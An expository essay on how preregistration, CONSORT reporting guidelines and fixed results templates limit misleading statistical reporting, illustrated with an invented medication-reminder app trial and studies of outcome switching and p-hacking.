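# Preregistration and Fixed Reporting Templates as Limits on Misleading Statistics

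## What a presenter can choose, and what a plan made in advance takes away

Preregistration means putting a study's question and methods on public record, with a date, before anyone knows the results. Two related tools are the reporting guideline, a checklist of what a study's written report must disclose, and the reporting template, a fixed form whose fields and tables the presenter has to fill in. Medical research adopted all three between the mid-1990s and the late 2000s. Psychology and related fields adopted preregistration in the 2010s.

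Preregistration and fixed reporting templates both address a weakness in statistical reports: the presenter can mislead readers without writing a single false number. The presenter is whoever turns data into a report for someone else, which may be a researcher, a company or an AI system that runs an analysis by itself. To mislead, the presenter need only wait until the results are in and then decide which ones to show.

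### An invented trial and three true headlines

In an invented trial, a company tests a phone app that reminds patients to take their medicines. It randomly assigns 1,000 patients to get the app and 1,000 to go without it. Some drop out. The company counts how many patients in each group were admitted to hospital at least once, and how many had any unplanned contact with health care, which includes admissions, emergency visits and calls to an out-of-hours doctor.

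| Outcome, and who counts | Without the app | With the app | Relative difference | Absolute difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission, everyone assigned | 20 of 1,000 | 12 of 1,000 | 40% lower | 8 fewer per 1,000 | about 0.15 |
| Hospital admission, those who finished | 18 of 900 | 8 of 800 | 50% lower | 10 fewer per 1,000 | about 0.09 |
| Any unplanned care contact, everyone assigned | 120 of 1,000 | 90 of 1,000 | 25% lower | 30 fewer per 1,000 | about 0.03 |

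The company's press office can use these results to write that the app cuts hospital admissions by 40%, that admissions halved among patients who completed the programme, or that the app significantly reduces unplanned care. Each headline is true, but each would give a reader who saw only that one a different idea of what the app does. A fourth headline could report that there were 12 admissions with the app and 20 without it, too few to be sure of anything, but a press office is unlikely to choose one so dull.

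The 40% depends on a choice of scale. A patient's risk of admission is 20 in 1,000 (2%) without the app and 12 in 1,000 (1.2%) with it. The absolute difference is 0.8 percentage points, or one patient kept out of hospital for every 125 who get the app. The relative difference is 0.8 divided by the starting risk of 2.0, or 40%. The relative figure doesn't show the starting risk. A fall from 200 admissions per 1,000 to 120 is also 40%, and so is a fall from 5 in 100,000 to 3. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues give a real case in *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*: a 25% reduction in the risk of dying from breast cancer with mammography screening means that one fewer woman in every 1,000 dies of it. Neither scale is honest in itself, since a presenter can give benefits in relative terms, where they look large, and side effects in absolute terms, where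 they look small.

The presenter gets "halved" by changing the denominator, the number of people over which a rate is calculated, to include only patients who finished the trial. Random assignment makes the two arms alike at the start, apart from chance, which is why they can be compared. Counting only finishers can make the arms less alike. In the invented trial, 200 patients stopped using the app, while 100 left the other arm. Four of the 200 went into hospital, which is 2%, twice the rate among the app users who stayed. In the arm without the app, the rate was 2% for both leavers and stayers. The change from "40% lower" to "halved" therefore comes entirely from leaving out a group of app users who did badly. Perhaps patients who were already getting worse stopped bothering with their phones. A figure for finishers can still show what happens to people who keep using the app, but it can't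 show that the app caused the difference.

The headline about unplanned care depends on the choice of outcome, and it appeals to the press office because it can include the word "significantly", which refers to a p-value. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than its observed value. The usual model is one in which the treatment does nothing. If the app were useless, luck would still send more patients to hospital from one arm than from the other in nearly every trial. A p-value of 0.15 means that in about 15 out of 100 such trials, luck alone would produce a gap of eight or more patients in either direction. For unplanned contacts, a gap at least as wide as the one in the table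 would occur in about 3 trials out of 100. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Wasserstein and Lazar recall the statistician George Cobb's complaint that colleges teach this threshold because journals use it, and journals use it because colleges taught it.

People routinely read more into p-values than that. The calculation starts by assuming that the app doesn't work, so a p of 0.15 does not mean that the app has an 85% chance of working. It also doesn't show that the app fails, because admissions are rare and a trial of this size would get below 0.05 only about three times in ten even if the app cut them from 20 per 1,000 to 12. A 95% confidence interval shows the uncertainty better. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 trials out of 100, and for admissions it runs from 19 fewer per 1,000 to 3 more. Unplanned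 contacts reach significance with a smaller relative effect, mainly because there are many more of them.

The p-value of 0.03 is misleading because of how the company arrived at it. If you test five unrelated outcomes of a useless app, the chance that at least one comes in under 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Even without a batch of tests, according to Wasserstein and Lazar, the same problem arises whenever researchers choose what to present based on the results and don't tell readers about the choice and its basis. They recommend disclosing every hypothesis explored and every analysis run. A reader of the third headline sees the 0.03 but can't know that somebody looked at admissions first.

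A presenter can report even this tiny trial in eight ways. Two outcomes and two denominators make four specifications, where a specification is one complete set of analysis choices (data, variables, exclusions and test). The presenter can state each one on either scale. Real studies have more outcomes, more time points, subgroups by age or sex, and other possible comparisons, such as with each patient's own record from the year before.

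### Three instruments and the moment at which each one binds

The presenter loses the choice of outcome only if someone names the outcome that counts before the results exist. Trialists call this the primary outcome. eCFR's *What definitions apply to this part?* defines it in US law as the outcome of greatest importance specified in the protocol (the written description of the trial). It is usually the outcome used in the power calculation, which determines how many patients the trial needs. Most trials have one primary outcome, though the regulation allows several. Secondary outcomes matter less but are still part of the plan. Under the same regulation, a sponsor who registers a trial has to give the name, metric and time point of each primary outcome. For the app, the entry might be hospital admission, measured as the proportion of patients with at least one admission within twelve months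 of assignment. Each part of that entry removes a later choice. Without the time point, the company could look at the results at three, six and twelve months and report whichever was best.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes preregistration as a public commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis plans before data collection. In practice, the commitment ranges from a short registry entry to a pre-analysis plan, a detailed advance statement of the variables, exclusions, statistical tests and decision rules. In the app trial, a registry entry that lists hospital admission as the primary outcome rules out presenting unplanned contacts as the main result. But if the entry does not specify how to handle dropouts, the company can still choose between 1,000 patients and 800, a choice that a pre-analysis plan would also settle.

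A registry provides a dated record to compare with the published report, though it can't stop the company from publishing whichever headline it likes. Anyone who compares the two documents can see outcome switching, such as a report that replaces admissions with unplanned contacts and doesn't mention the change. This check depends on the record's date. *Clinical Trials*, the current policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), asks journals to require registration at or before the first patient's consent. It lists preventing selective reporting among the purposes of registration, and states that registering afterwards, for example when submitting the manuscript, "meets none of these purposes". Nelson, Tse and colleagues, in *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, checked 100 registered trials with results published in 2024 and found that 23 were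 registered late.

A reporting guideline applies at write-up, when the presenter already knows the results. That is too late to settle which outcome matters, but the guideline can still require disclosure. The best-known one is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which covers randomised trials. Its current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), calls for both absolute and relative effects when the outcome is a yes-or-no event such as admission. An author who follows it has to print "8 fewer per 1,000" in the same paper as "40% lower", but can choose where. Hopewell and colleagues disclaim any "rigid structure" and ask only that authors address each item somewhere in the article. The 40% can therefore appear in the title and the 8 in a table near the end, and the guideline does not apply to press releases.

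Mandated tables constrain the reported results themselves. Someone other than the presenter draws up a table shell, which is a results table with fixed rows, columns and denominators but empty cells, and the presenter only fills it in. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry, works largely this way. One of its specimen forms, *Outcome Measure Template Example 1* (2017), concerns a comparison of low-dose aspirin with beta blockers. The presenter gives the outcome a title (here the number of participants with a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular causes) and a time frame (up to two years), and marks it as primary, secondary, otherwise pre-specified or post hoc (thought of afterwards). The app company could enter its unplanned contacts on such a form, but it would have to tick one of these categories. Ticking the wrong one would be a false statement, whereas a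 well-chosen headline can mislead without being false. The form is only partly a shell, since sponsors still write the outcome titles and describe the groups themselves.

A presenter can fill in every cell of a form correctly and still state a misleading conclusion. Putting the conclusion into words, which this report calls the verdict, is a separate step from reporting the numbers. In a case central to the history of trial registration, the verdict did not match the numbers.

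### How the instruments came about

Registries were first meant to address unpublished trials, not switched outcomes. *Registering transparency* (Fernández-González, 2023) traces the idea of a registry for all of medicine to a letter by Thomas Chalmers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1977. John Simes provided the first strong evidence for the idea in 1986, when he pooled published trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, then pooled registered ones, and got different results. The US Congress ordered a registry in 1997 for trials of experimental drugs against serious or life-threatening diseases. The resulting site, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in February 2000 and was meant in large part for patients and their doctors, according to its own *History, Policies, and Laws*.

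In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud, accusing the drug company of withholding negative findings on the use of its antidepressant Paxil in children. One of the trials, Study 329, had ended in 1998. According to Fernández-González, a company memo that year advised against admitting that the trial had failed to demonstrate efficacy, because doing so would hurt the drug's profile. The journal article that reported the results in 2001 included the data on suicidal risk in one table, but it concluded that the drug was effective and well tolerated in adolescents.

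Later in 2004, ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration* announced that the 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if its investigators had registered it at or before the start of enrolment. The rule covered every trial that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and older trials had to be registered by September of that year. The editors argued mostly from concealed trials, but they also required each registry entry to define the primary and secondary outcomes, which let readers compare the outcomes a trial reported with those it had registered. In 2007 Congress passed a law that requires registration and summary results for certain trials and allows fines of up to $10,000 a day. The results database, with its fixed tables, opened in September 2008.

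The editors' rule had force because researchers' careers depend on publication, but authors whose trials were rejected could submit them to another journal. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* found that many trials The BMJ had rejected for late registration later appeared in other high-impact journals that claim to follow the same rule, often with no mention of the late registration.

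CONSORT arose separately, because readers were frustrated that they could not tell from a paper what the investigators had done. Two groups published proposals for reporting standards in 1994, and an editorial in *JAMA* suggested that they combine. The merged statement contained 21 items and a flow chart of patients' progress through the trial (Altman, 1996, *Better reporting of randomised controlled trials*). Revisions followed in 2001, 2010 and 2025, and the list now has 30 items.

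Psychology came to preregistration through its replication crisis, when many published findings did not hold up in repeat studies. Vaccaro cites the best-known measurement, by the Open Science Collaboration in 2015, in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, against 36% of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large. Psychologists had been choosing, often without noticing, when to stop collecting data, whom to exclude and which outcome to write up. These choices, similar to those open to the app company, got most of the blame, and outright fraud was a minor part of the explanation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preregistration Becoming the Norm in Psychological Science* credits the theoretical case to a 2012 article by E. J. Wagenmakers and colleagues, who called for "purely confirmatory research", meaning tests that researchers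 specify in full before they see the data. By 2026 researchers in psychology and neighbouring fields had put more than 100,000 public registrations on a single platform, OSF Registries, by Vaccaro's count, while ClinicalTrials.gov held over half a million entries.

### Removed, moved or only made visible

What these instruments do to the presenter's choices is less obvious than it looks, and the app trial can come out in several ways.

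Suppose the company registers hospital admission as its primary outcome, counts everyone assigned, and has to report in a table with cells only for that result. The table then shows 20 of 1,000 against 12 of 1,000, with a p-value of 0.15. It has no cell for the figure that halved, so the presenter can no longer choose which result to show, at least in the table.

Suppose the company's statistician, while drafting the plan, realizes that admissions are rare and that a trial of 2,000 patients will probably miss an effect on them. The statistician names unplanned care contacts as the primary outcome instead. The company reports that outcome as planned, and it is 25% lower, with p at 0.03. Because the company picked the outcome before seeing any results, the p-value can be interpreted in the usual way. But a patient who cares about staying out of hospital is no better served than before. The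 decision has moved to the template designer, the person or body that decides which outcomes, comparisons, denominators and fields a report must contain. Here the designer and the presenter work for the same company, but a regulator or a journal could design the template instead. The company would then lose the decision to someone whose interests and knowledge are different and not necessarily better.

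Or suppose that the company registers admissions, gets its 0.15, and leads with unplanned contacts anyway, correctly marked as post hoc. It has broken no disclosure rule. A careful reader will discount the result, but one who stops at the headline will believe what the company hoped. In this case, preregistration and the reporting template make the company's choice visible but don't prevent it, so how much they protect readers depends on who reads the label.

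In a single report, the plan may fix the denominator but leave the presenter free to word the verdict. The presenter may still choose the primary outcome, but has to do so earlier, when writing the plan. How far a fixed template can keep any presenter honest depends on which choices it removes, moves earlier or leaves open in practice, not just on paper. The same is true for an AI system that can run through a thousand specifications in the time the company's statistician needs for one.

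## Fixing the outcome, the comparison and the analysis before the data

A plan removes only the choices that it spells out. Hospital admission is easy to specify because people mostly agree on what a night in hospital is. A one-word registry entry such as "pain", "anxiety" or "depression" can cover dozens of results.

### How one word becomes dozens of outcomes

Zarin, Tse and colleagues (2011), in *The ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*, list five parts that a registry entry needs to specify a single outcome. The domain is the broad thing of interest, such as anxiety. The measure is usually a named questionnaire, and the metric is the quantity researchers take from each participant's scores, such as the change since the start of the trial. The method of aggregation turns those individual values into one figure for the group, such as a mean or a percentage. The last part is the time point.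 The table uses their anxiety example, with three invented follow-up visits.

| Part | Options if the entry just reads "anxiety" | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Beck Anxiety Inventory, Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale, Fear Questionnaire | 3 |
| Metric | score at the visit, change from baseline, time until an event such as recovery | 3 |
| Method of aggregation | mean, median, share of participants whose score fell by at least 50%, share whose score fell by at least 8 points | 4 |
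| Time point | 6, 12 or 24 weeks | 3 |

Multiplying gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 outcomes. Some combinations make no sense, since a score at one visit can't be summarised as the share of people who improved by half. If you allow all four methods for the change from baseline but only the mean and the median for the other two metrics, each scale has eight outcomes per visit, for a total of 72. A presenter could truthfully report any of the 72 under the heading "anxiety".

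In *Caveat emptor*, Li, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues (2018) collected everything they could find on 21 trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain. For pain intensity at around eight weeks, they counted 8 measures, 2 metrics and 39 methods of aggregation, which the trials had combined into 119 different outcomes. Someone summarising the trials could choose from all 119, though no single presenter could. *Practical guidance for using multiple data sources in systematic reviews and meta‐analyses* reports that gabapentin reduced pain by an average of 0.45 standard deviations using the largest effect reported for each trial, but by only 0.06, which is indistinguishable from no effect, using the smallest.

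The method of aggregation may be the easiest of the parts to abuse. Li and colleagues quote a Pfizer study of the painkiller celecoxib in which the investigators compared several ways of scoring the same patients. Counting as a "responder" anyone with 20% less pain or 10% more activity gave much larger differences from placebo than pain scores alone. The investigators reported this openly, as a finding about measurement. A company that found the same thing in its own data could make its drug look more effective by reporting the responder result without disclosing the comparison.

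Registry entries often omit these parts. When Zarin and colleagues checked the first primary outcome of 100 randomly chosen trials in 2010, 36 entries gave only a domain and another 25 added a measure but no metric. Only 13 specified the method of aggregation. US regulations and the CONSORT guideline have since adopted their framework, but a vague entry can still meet the journal editors' current requirements. *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trial that registered a depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, "at week 0, 4, 8, and 12". Up to 27 different results would fit that entry.

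Ying and colleagues tested their own scheme on 3,424 outcomes from 225 trials, and the resulting version has six parts. They replace the method of aggregation with two narrower items: whether each person's value is a continuous number or a category, and any cutoff, such as the 50% fall in the anxiety example. They treat how to summarise a whole group, by a mean or a percentage, as a separate decision that belongs to the comparison between groups.

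### What the open choices do to a p-value

With five unrelated outcomes, a useless app had a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The same reasoning works for any number of independent tests, k. The chance that all of them stay above the threshold is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, and the chance of at least one false positive is what remains:

1 − 0.95ᵏ

With 20 outcomes this comes to 64%. About half of these flukes would make the treatment look harmful, which wouldn't help a company sell its app. If you count only the flukes in the treatment's favour, the formula becomes 1 − 0.975ᵏ, which gives 12% for 5 outcomes and 40% for 20.

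The formula overstates the risk of a false positive when outcomes are correlated, as anxiety scales are when the same people fill them in. If two scales agreed perfectly, testing both would add no risk. The true risk for the 72 versions of anxiety is therefore well below the formula's 98%, though still above 5%, and how far above depends on the data.

A researcher who wants to test several outcomes can correct for the higher chance of a false positive. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 5 outcomes, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.01 for each, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive just under 5%. But the correction works only if the number of tests is right, and a complete plan is the most direct way for a reader to find out whether it was 1 or 72.

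Naming a single primary outcome keeps k at 1 for the main question. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to a guideline on what trial protocols must contain, recommends this and notes that up to 38% of trials have defined more than one. Most of the trials with posted results that Zarin and colleagues examined had one or two primary outcomes, but one had 71.

### The comparison, and what happens to people who drop out of it

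Defining the outcome precisely doesn't settle what the trial compares. Drug regulators and companies address this with E9(R1), an International Council for Harmonisation guideline under which trialists should state their estimand, the exact quantity the trial is meant to estimate. Ying and colleagues summarise an estimand as the outcome, the population, the treatments, a summary measure for comparing the groups, and a rule for intercurrent events. Intercurrent events happen to patients after the trial has begun and change what their outcome means or whether they have one.

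In the app trial, 200 of the 1,000 patients with the app stopped using it. One possible rule is to count their admissions like anyone else's, which gives the comparison of 12 with 20. This comparison shows what happens if doctors offer the app to patients like these, which is what a health service would want to know. Another rule is to estimate what would have happened if all 1,000 had kept using it. Nobody observed that, so the statistician has to model how the 200 would have fared. The "halved" figure for finishers can't replace that model, because patients who stopped may differ from those who continued.

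Death is an intercurrent event too. A patient who dies at home in the second month has no later admissions, so a table of admissions would count that patient as a success. The company could avoid this by counting death or admission, whichever comes first, as the bad outcome. Each of these rules is defensible for some purpose, so the company has to choose one before seeing the results. E9(R1) recommends stating the estimand in the protocol, the statistical analysis plan and the report. The journal editors' registration policy has no such provision, so the estimand may appear only in documents that readers of the registry never open.

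### Exclusions and decision rules

The plan also has to specify which data will be analysed. Suppose a psychologist runs an online experiment and decides afterwards to drop people who answered carelessly. If "carelessly" can mean finishing in under two minutes, finishing in under three minutes or getting a trick question wrong, the psychologist can choose among several datasets. A binding plan would state the minimum time in seconds and how to treat people who skip questions. Missing answers matter as much as exclusions. In the gabapentin trials, Li and colleagues found four ways of deciding which patients to analyse and five ways of handling missing data, which turned the 119 outcomes into 287 results.

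Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, lists the main contents of a plan for an economics experiment: the variables, the data-cleaning procedures and the regression specifications, which are the exact equations the researcher will fit. A complete plan also needs decision rules that specify the threshold for significance, the result that would count against the hypothesis, and the analysis to use if the data do not suit the planned one.

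The rules on whether the test is one-sided and when the trial stops are easy to overlook. A one-sided test counts only results in the predicted direction, and it halves the p-value when the result goes that way. The app company's figure for patients who finished the trial has a two-sided p-value of about 0.09. If the company switched to a one-sided test after seeing that number, it could report a p-value just under 0.05. A researcher who tests the data at five evenly spaced points during a trial, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false positive rather than 5%. Trials may stop early for good reasons, but the plan has to fix when anyone will look at the data and adjust the significance threshold for those extra looks.

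### Whether binding works

In *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel evaluated an aid programme in Sierra Leone that gave randomly chosen villages grants and help in organising themselves, with the aim of making village decision-making more inclusive. The economists had written down their hypotheses and outcomes beforehand. Following that plan, they found short-run gains in local public goods and economic conditions, but no lasting change in how villages made decisions or acted together. They then showed that, without the plan, they could have picked from the many outcomes they had measured to argue either that the programme strengthened local institutions or that it weakened them.

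Both stories use the same villages and the same data, so differences between studies can't explain the contrast. The exercise can't show how often researchers make misleading selections, because the authors looked for them on purpose.

To estimate how often results are selected for significance, economists examine large collections of published results. They convert each result to a z-score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A z-score of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Without selection, values just above 1.96 should be about as common as values just below it. A pile-up just above suggests that researchers tried analyses until one was significant (p-hacking), or that nonsignificant results were never published. The method can't distinguish between these explanations, and it misses p-hacking that pushed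 a result far past the threshold.

*Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examines 15,992 test statistics from 314 randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Eighty-three of the articles reported trials that had been registered before their end date. Among results close to the significance threshold, those from registered trials were 2 percentage points less likely to be significant, a difference that chance could easily explain. In a second analysis, significant results were about 1.65 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones, whether or not the trial had been registered.

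The results changed when they separated the registered trials with a pre-analysis plan, which the economists' registry invites but doesn't require, from those without one. In the 44 articles with a plan, results near the threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to be just significant than in the 39 without one. Significant results had a publication advantage of 1.38 to 1 with a plan and 2.09 to 1 without. This fits the idea that a short registry entry leaves too much undecided, since some entries described an outcome only as "health outcomes".

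This result is tentative, though. Brodeur and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory because they hadn't planned it in advance. They found no difference at the 10% significance threshold. They also found no reliable link between how specific a registration was and p-hacking, which is odd if detail is what constrains researchers. And the trials with plans looked better than registered trials without plans, but not better than unregistered trials. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this could reflect who chooses to register. Perhaps some economists registered only because a journal required it, left the optional field for a plan empty, and were less careful to begin with.

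The evidence on registration alone is different for drug trials. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) examined 4,810 pre-approval drug trials from ClinicalTrials.gov. In the 1,206 trials registered after they had started, z-scores for primary outcomes were 54% more frequent just above 1.96 than just below. There was no such jump in the 3,604 trials registered on time, or in either group's secondary outcomes, on which less money depends.

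Sponsors who register on time may also be more honest in other ways. Decker and Ottaviani therefore compared punctual and late trials by the same sponsor, and the gap in results near the threshold remained, at 10 to 12 percentage points, though the estimate became less certain. The gap also shrank when they widened the band of results around the threshold. The comparison can't cover the many trials that never reported, and only 9.5% of the eligible trials had posted an exact p-value. Both pairs of findings also have to be weighed against an earlier study, in which Albert Fang, Grant Gordon and Macartan Humphreys found no change in published p-values after medical journals began to require registration.

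Differences in timing and analysis plans may explain why registration would matter for drugs and not for economics. Decker and Ottaviani counted only trials registered by their start, whereas the economics study included those registered at any time before they ended. ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't ask for a complete analysis plan either, but according to Li and colleagues, industry sponsors usually write one anyway. Drug trials registered on time may therefore often have a detailed plan held elsewhere. If so, the two studies agree more than they seem to, but neither tested this.

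*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large heart trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials also found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their investigators had been free to report that measure as the primary outcome, the success rate might have been about the same as before 2000.

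Kaplan and Irvin state that their design can't show whether registration caused the fall from 57% to 8%, because other things also changed around 2000. They checked whether later trials faced tougher comparisons and found that they used placebos about as often as earlier ones. They couldn't rule out the effect of better ordinary heart care, which leaves a new treatment less to add. The institute had also become more involved in running trials.

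Their own list of trials raises a further doubt, because 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Registration on the site can't have bound those investigators from the start, though it could still have stopped them from changing the outcome at the end. Disappointing results are also normal for the biggest trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The 8% is low compared with that figure, but the 57% is high and needs explaining just as much.

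Psychologists have tried a stronger form of commitment, the Registered Report. A journal reviews the introduction and methods before the researchers collect any data, and it promises to publish the article whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 Registered Reports published in psychology by November 2018 with 152 ordinary articles. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

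Some of the 52-point gap probably comes from differences in the kinds of study. Researchers may choose Registered Reports to test ideas they doubt or to repeat findings they distrust. The ordinary articles came from a search for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis", according to an earlier version of the paper, and articles that use this phrase may not be typical. More important for the question of plans, a Registered Report both fixes the analysis and prevents the journal from turning down a paper because its result is dull.

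Ordinary preregistration, which fixes the plan without a promise to publish, has a weaker record than Registered Reports. In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues reviewed the evidence across disciplines and found it mixed for preregistration and much clearer for Registered Reports. They found only one comparison that looked at ordinary preregistration by itself. In that 2024 study, van den Akker and colleagues found no evidence that preregistration reduced p-hacking, although preregistered studies did have larger samples. This may be partly because researchers often depart from their plans without mentioning it. But the contrast with Registered Reports also suggests that much of their benefit comes from the promise to publish, which a researcher can't supply alone.

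### Whether it is worth the cost

A good plan takes time because an economist with a dozen outcomes and a long survey has to foresee hundreds of small decisions. Brodeur and colleagues point out that this is hardest for people without research assistants, such as those early in their careers. Researchers who have written such plans seem to find the extra work bearable. In a survey that Pick and colleagues cite, they reported much better analysis plans, hypotheses and designs, with slightly longer projects and slightly more stress. These are opinions, and the study of z-scores is better evidence of whether the plans changed any results.

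Olken accepts that plans greatly reduce data-mining if researchers have to report everything they specified, but he concludes that in many contexts the benefits may be smaller than people first expected. The economics data give him some support, because there is less selective publication among randomised trials, where plans are most common. In the trials that Brodeur and colleagues studied, a significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one. An earlier analysis put the figure at 4.72 for studies using instrumental variables, a method for drawing causal conclusions without an experiment. Those studies usually rely on existing data, and it is hard for researchers to prove that they wrote a plan before looking at the data.

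A more worrying drawback is that researchers may miss effects they didn't plan for. Suppose the app does nothing for admissions but sharply reduces overdoses, because patients stop taking the same pill twice, and nobody had thought of overdoses when writing the plan. Lucas Coffman and Muriel Niederle, in *Pre-analysis Plans Have Limited Upside, Especially Where Replications Are Feasible* (2015), argue that researchers held too tightly to a plan may never look for such effects, and that repeating a study is often a better protection against false findings. If a second trial also finds fewer overdoses, it hardly matters how the first team got the idea.

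That works where studies are easy to repeat. A laboratory experiment with students may take a few weeks to repeat, but nobody is going to rerun a ten-year heart trial to check whether the researchers switched outcomes. *In Praise of Moderation* (2020), by Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues, offers a compromise for economists. As Brodeur and colleagues describe it, researchers publish a short report giving the results of the planned analyses as far as possible, then write a separate full paper that need not follow the plan. The overdoses would appear in the full paper, and readers could look up the result of the planned test in the short report. I think the proposal, as written, answers most of the worry about discovery, but it adds work and depends on people reading the short report.

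Aba Szollosi and colleagues raise a different objection in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020). They argue that psychology's problem is weak theories, which a plan does nothing to repair. Suppose the company preregisters the prediction that reminders will help left-handed patients most, though no account of how reminders work implies this. If the result is significant, the company has made a lucky guess, and nobody understands reminders any better. A strong theory would already dictate which test to run, leaving little for a plan to decide.

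Daniel Lakens had made a more modest case for plans in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science* (2019), and it works as a reply. He argues that a plan lets other people judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely it was to prove the prediction wrong if it was wrong. With a plan on record, a reader knows that the company tested only left-handers and did not search through twenty subgroups, which would have had a 40% chance of producing at least one fluke in the app's favour. The reader can still think the idea silly. I find no real contradiction between the two positions, because a bad theory is a different kind of error from the one a plan guards against.

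Brodeur and colleagues lean towards making plans compulsory, with minimum standards of detail, but they warn that their evidence covers only plans that economists chose to attach. Once a journal requires a plan from everyone, researchers who don't want to be bound will write them too, and they can make them as vague as the rules allow.

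## Fixing the denominators and the tables

Even when a study is carefully planned, the person writing the report already knows which results look good. A reporting guideline can require the writer to disclose certain facts, and a fixed table also determines which numbers appear side by side.

### What CONSORT makes trialists disclose

Many items in CONSORT 2025 concern background and methods, such as who paid for the trial and how investigators assigned patients. A few apply directly to the app company's three headlines.

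One of these is participant flow. For each group, authors have to state how many people they randomly assigned, how many received the treatment and how many they analysed for the primary outcome, with reasons for every loss or exclusion. The blank form, *CONSORT 2025 Flow Diagram* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), starts with the people assessed for eligibility and ends with two boxes, one per group, for the numbers analysed and excluded. If the app company based its main result on patients who finished, those boxes would show 800 analysed and 200 excluded with the app, and 900 analysed and 100 excluded without it. Readers would see that the company had left out twice as many people from the app group, but not that four of the 200 had gone into hospital, because the diagram gives the number of patients and not what happened to them.

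Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, strongly recommend the diagram but add that there is "no specific, prescribed format". Many authors omit it or leave it incomplete. *Eligible Infants Included in Neonatal Clinical Trials and Reasons for Noninclusion* found a diagram in 76.6% of articles on trials with newborn babies, but the full set of numbers with reasons in only 55.0%.

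Authors also have to define who is in each analysis. An intention-to-treat analysis counts all randomised participants in the groups they were assigned to. A "modified" intention-to-treat analysis leaves some people out, and readers can't tell from the label which ones. Hopewell and colleagues advise authors to avoid the label and describe who was counted, although one of the passages they reprint as good reporting uses it.

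For every primary and secondary outcome, CONSORT requires the number of people analysed in each group, the number with data, the result in each group, and the size of the effect with its confidence interval. For a yes-or-no outcome, it requires both the absolute and the relative effect. In one of the guideline's examples, 31.9% of babies who got a treatment early had died or still needed oxygen by their due date, against 38.2% of those who got it later and selectively. The example gives both a risk ratio of 0.84 (a 16% relative reduction) and an absolute difference of 6.3 percentage points. Both clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate an effect if they see only the relative figure.

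A relative effect can be reported as a ratio of risks or a ratio of odds. Another of the guideline's examples comes from a trial of exercise, in which 43 of 139 patients with usual care (31%) had moderate to severe pain after a year, compared with 22 of 135 who exercised (16%). The risk with usual care was 1.9 times as high, but the table gives an odds ratio of 2.41. Odds are the number of patients with pain divided by the number without it (43 to 96, and 22 to 113), and for a common outcome like this one, the odds ratio is larger than the ratio of risks. The researchers had also adjusted the odds ratio statistically. A reader who takes 2.41 for a ratio of risks will think that exercise helped more than it did. The table also has no column for the absolute difference, though readers can work it out from the percentages.

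CONSORT also requires authors to report important changes made after the trial began, with reasons. In a trial that Hopewell and colleagues cite, the original primary outcome was death from any cause. The trial's monitoring board, reviewing the data without knowing which group was which, found too few deaths overall for the trial to work as planned. The steering committee then added a second primary outcome, death or admission to hospital for heart trouble. The committee could not have chosen it to make the treatment look better, because no one making the decision knew which group was doing better. The app company could have made a similar change if it had noticed early that admissions were rare in both groups combined. If it made the change after comparing the groups, CONSORT would still only require it to disclose that.

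The last of these items separates planned analyses from post hoc ones. Hopewell and colleagues cite a survey of 72 surgical trials, 27 of which reported a total of 54 subgroup analyses. The investigators chose 91% of those analyses after the fact. Only 6% used the right test, which checks whether the treatment effect differs between subgroups. Finding a significant result in women and a non-significant one in men doesn't show that the treatment works better in women.

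The app company could still open its article with the result for unplanned care. CONSORT's separate list for abstracts includes the primary outcome's result in each group, so the 20 and the 12 would have to appear there too. But the authors write the conclusion, and the checklist requires only that their interpretation be "consistent with results".

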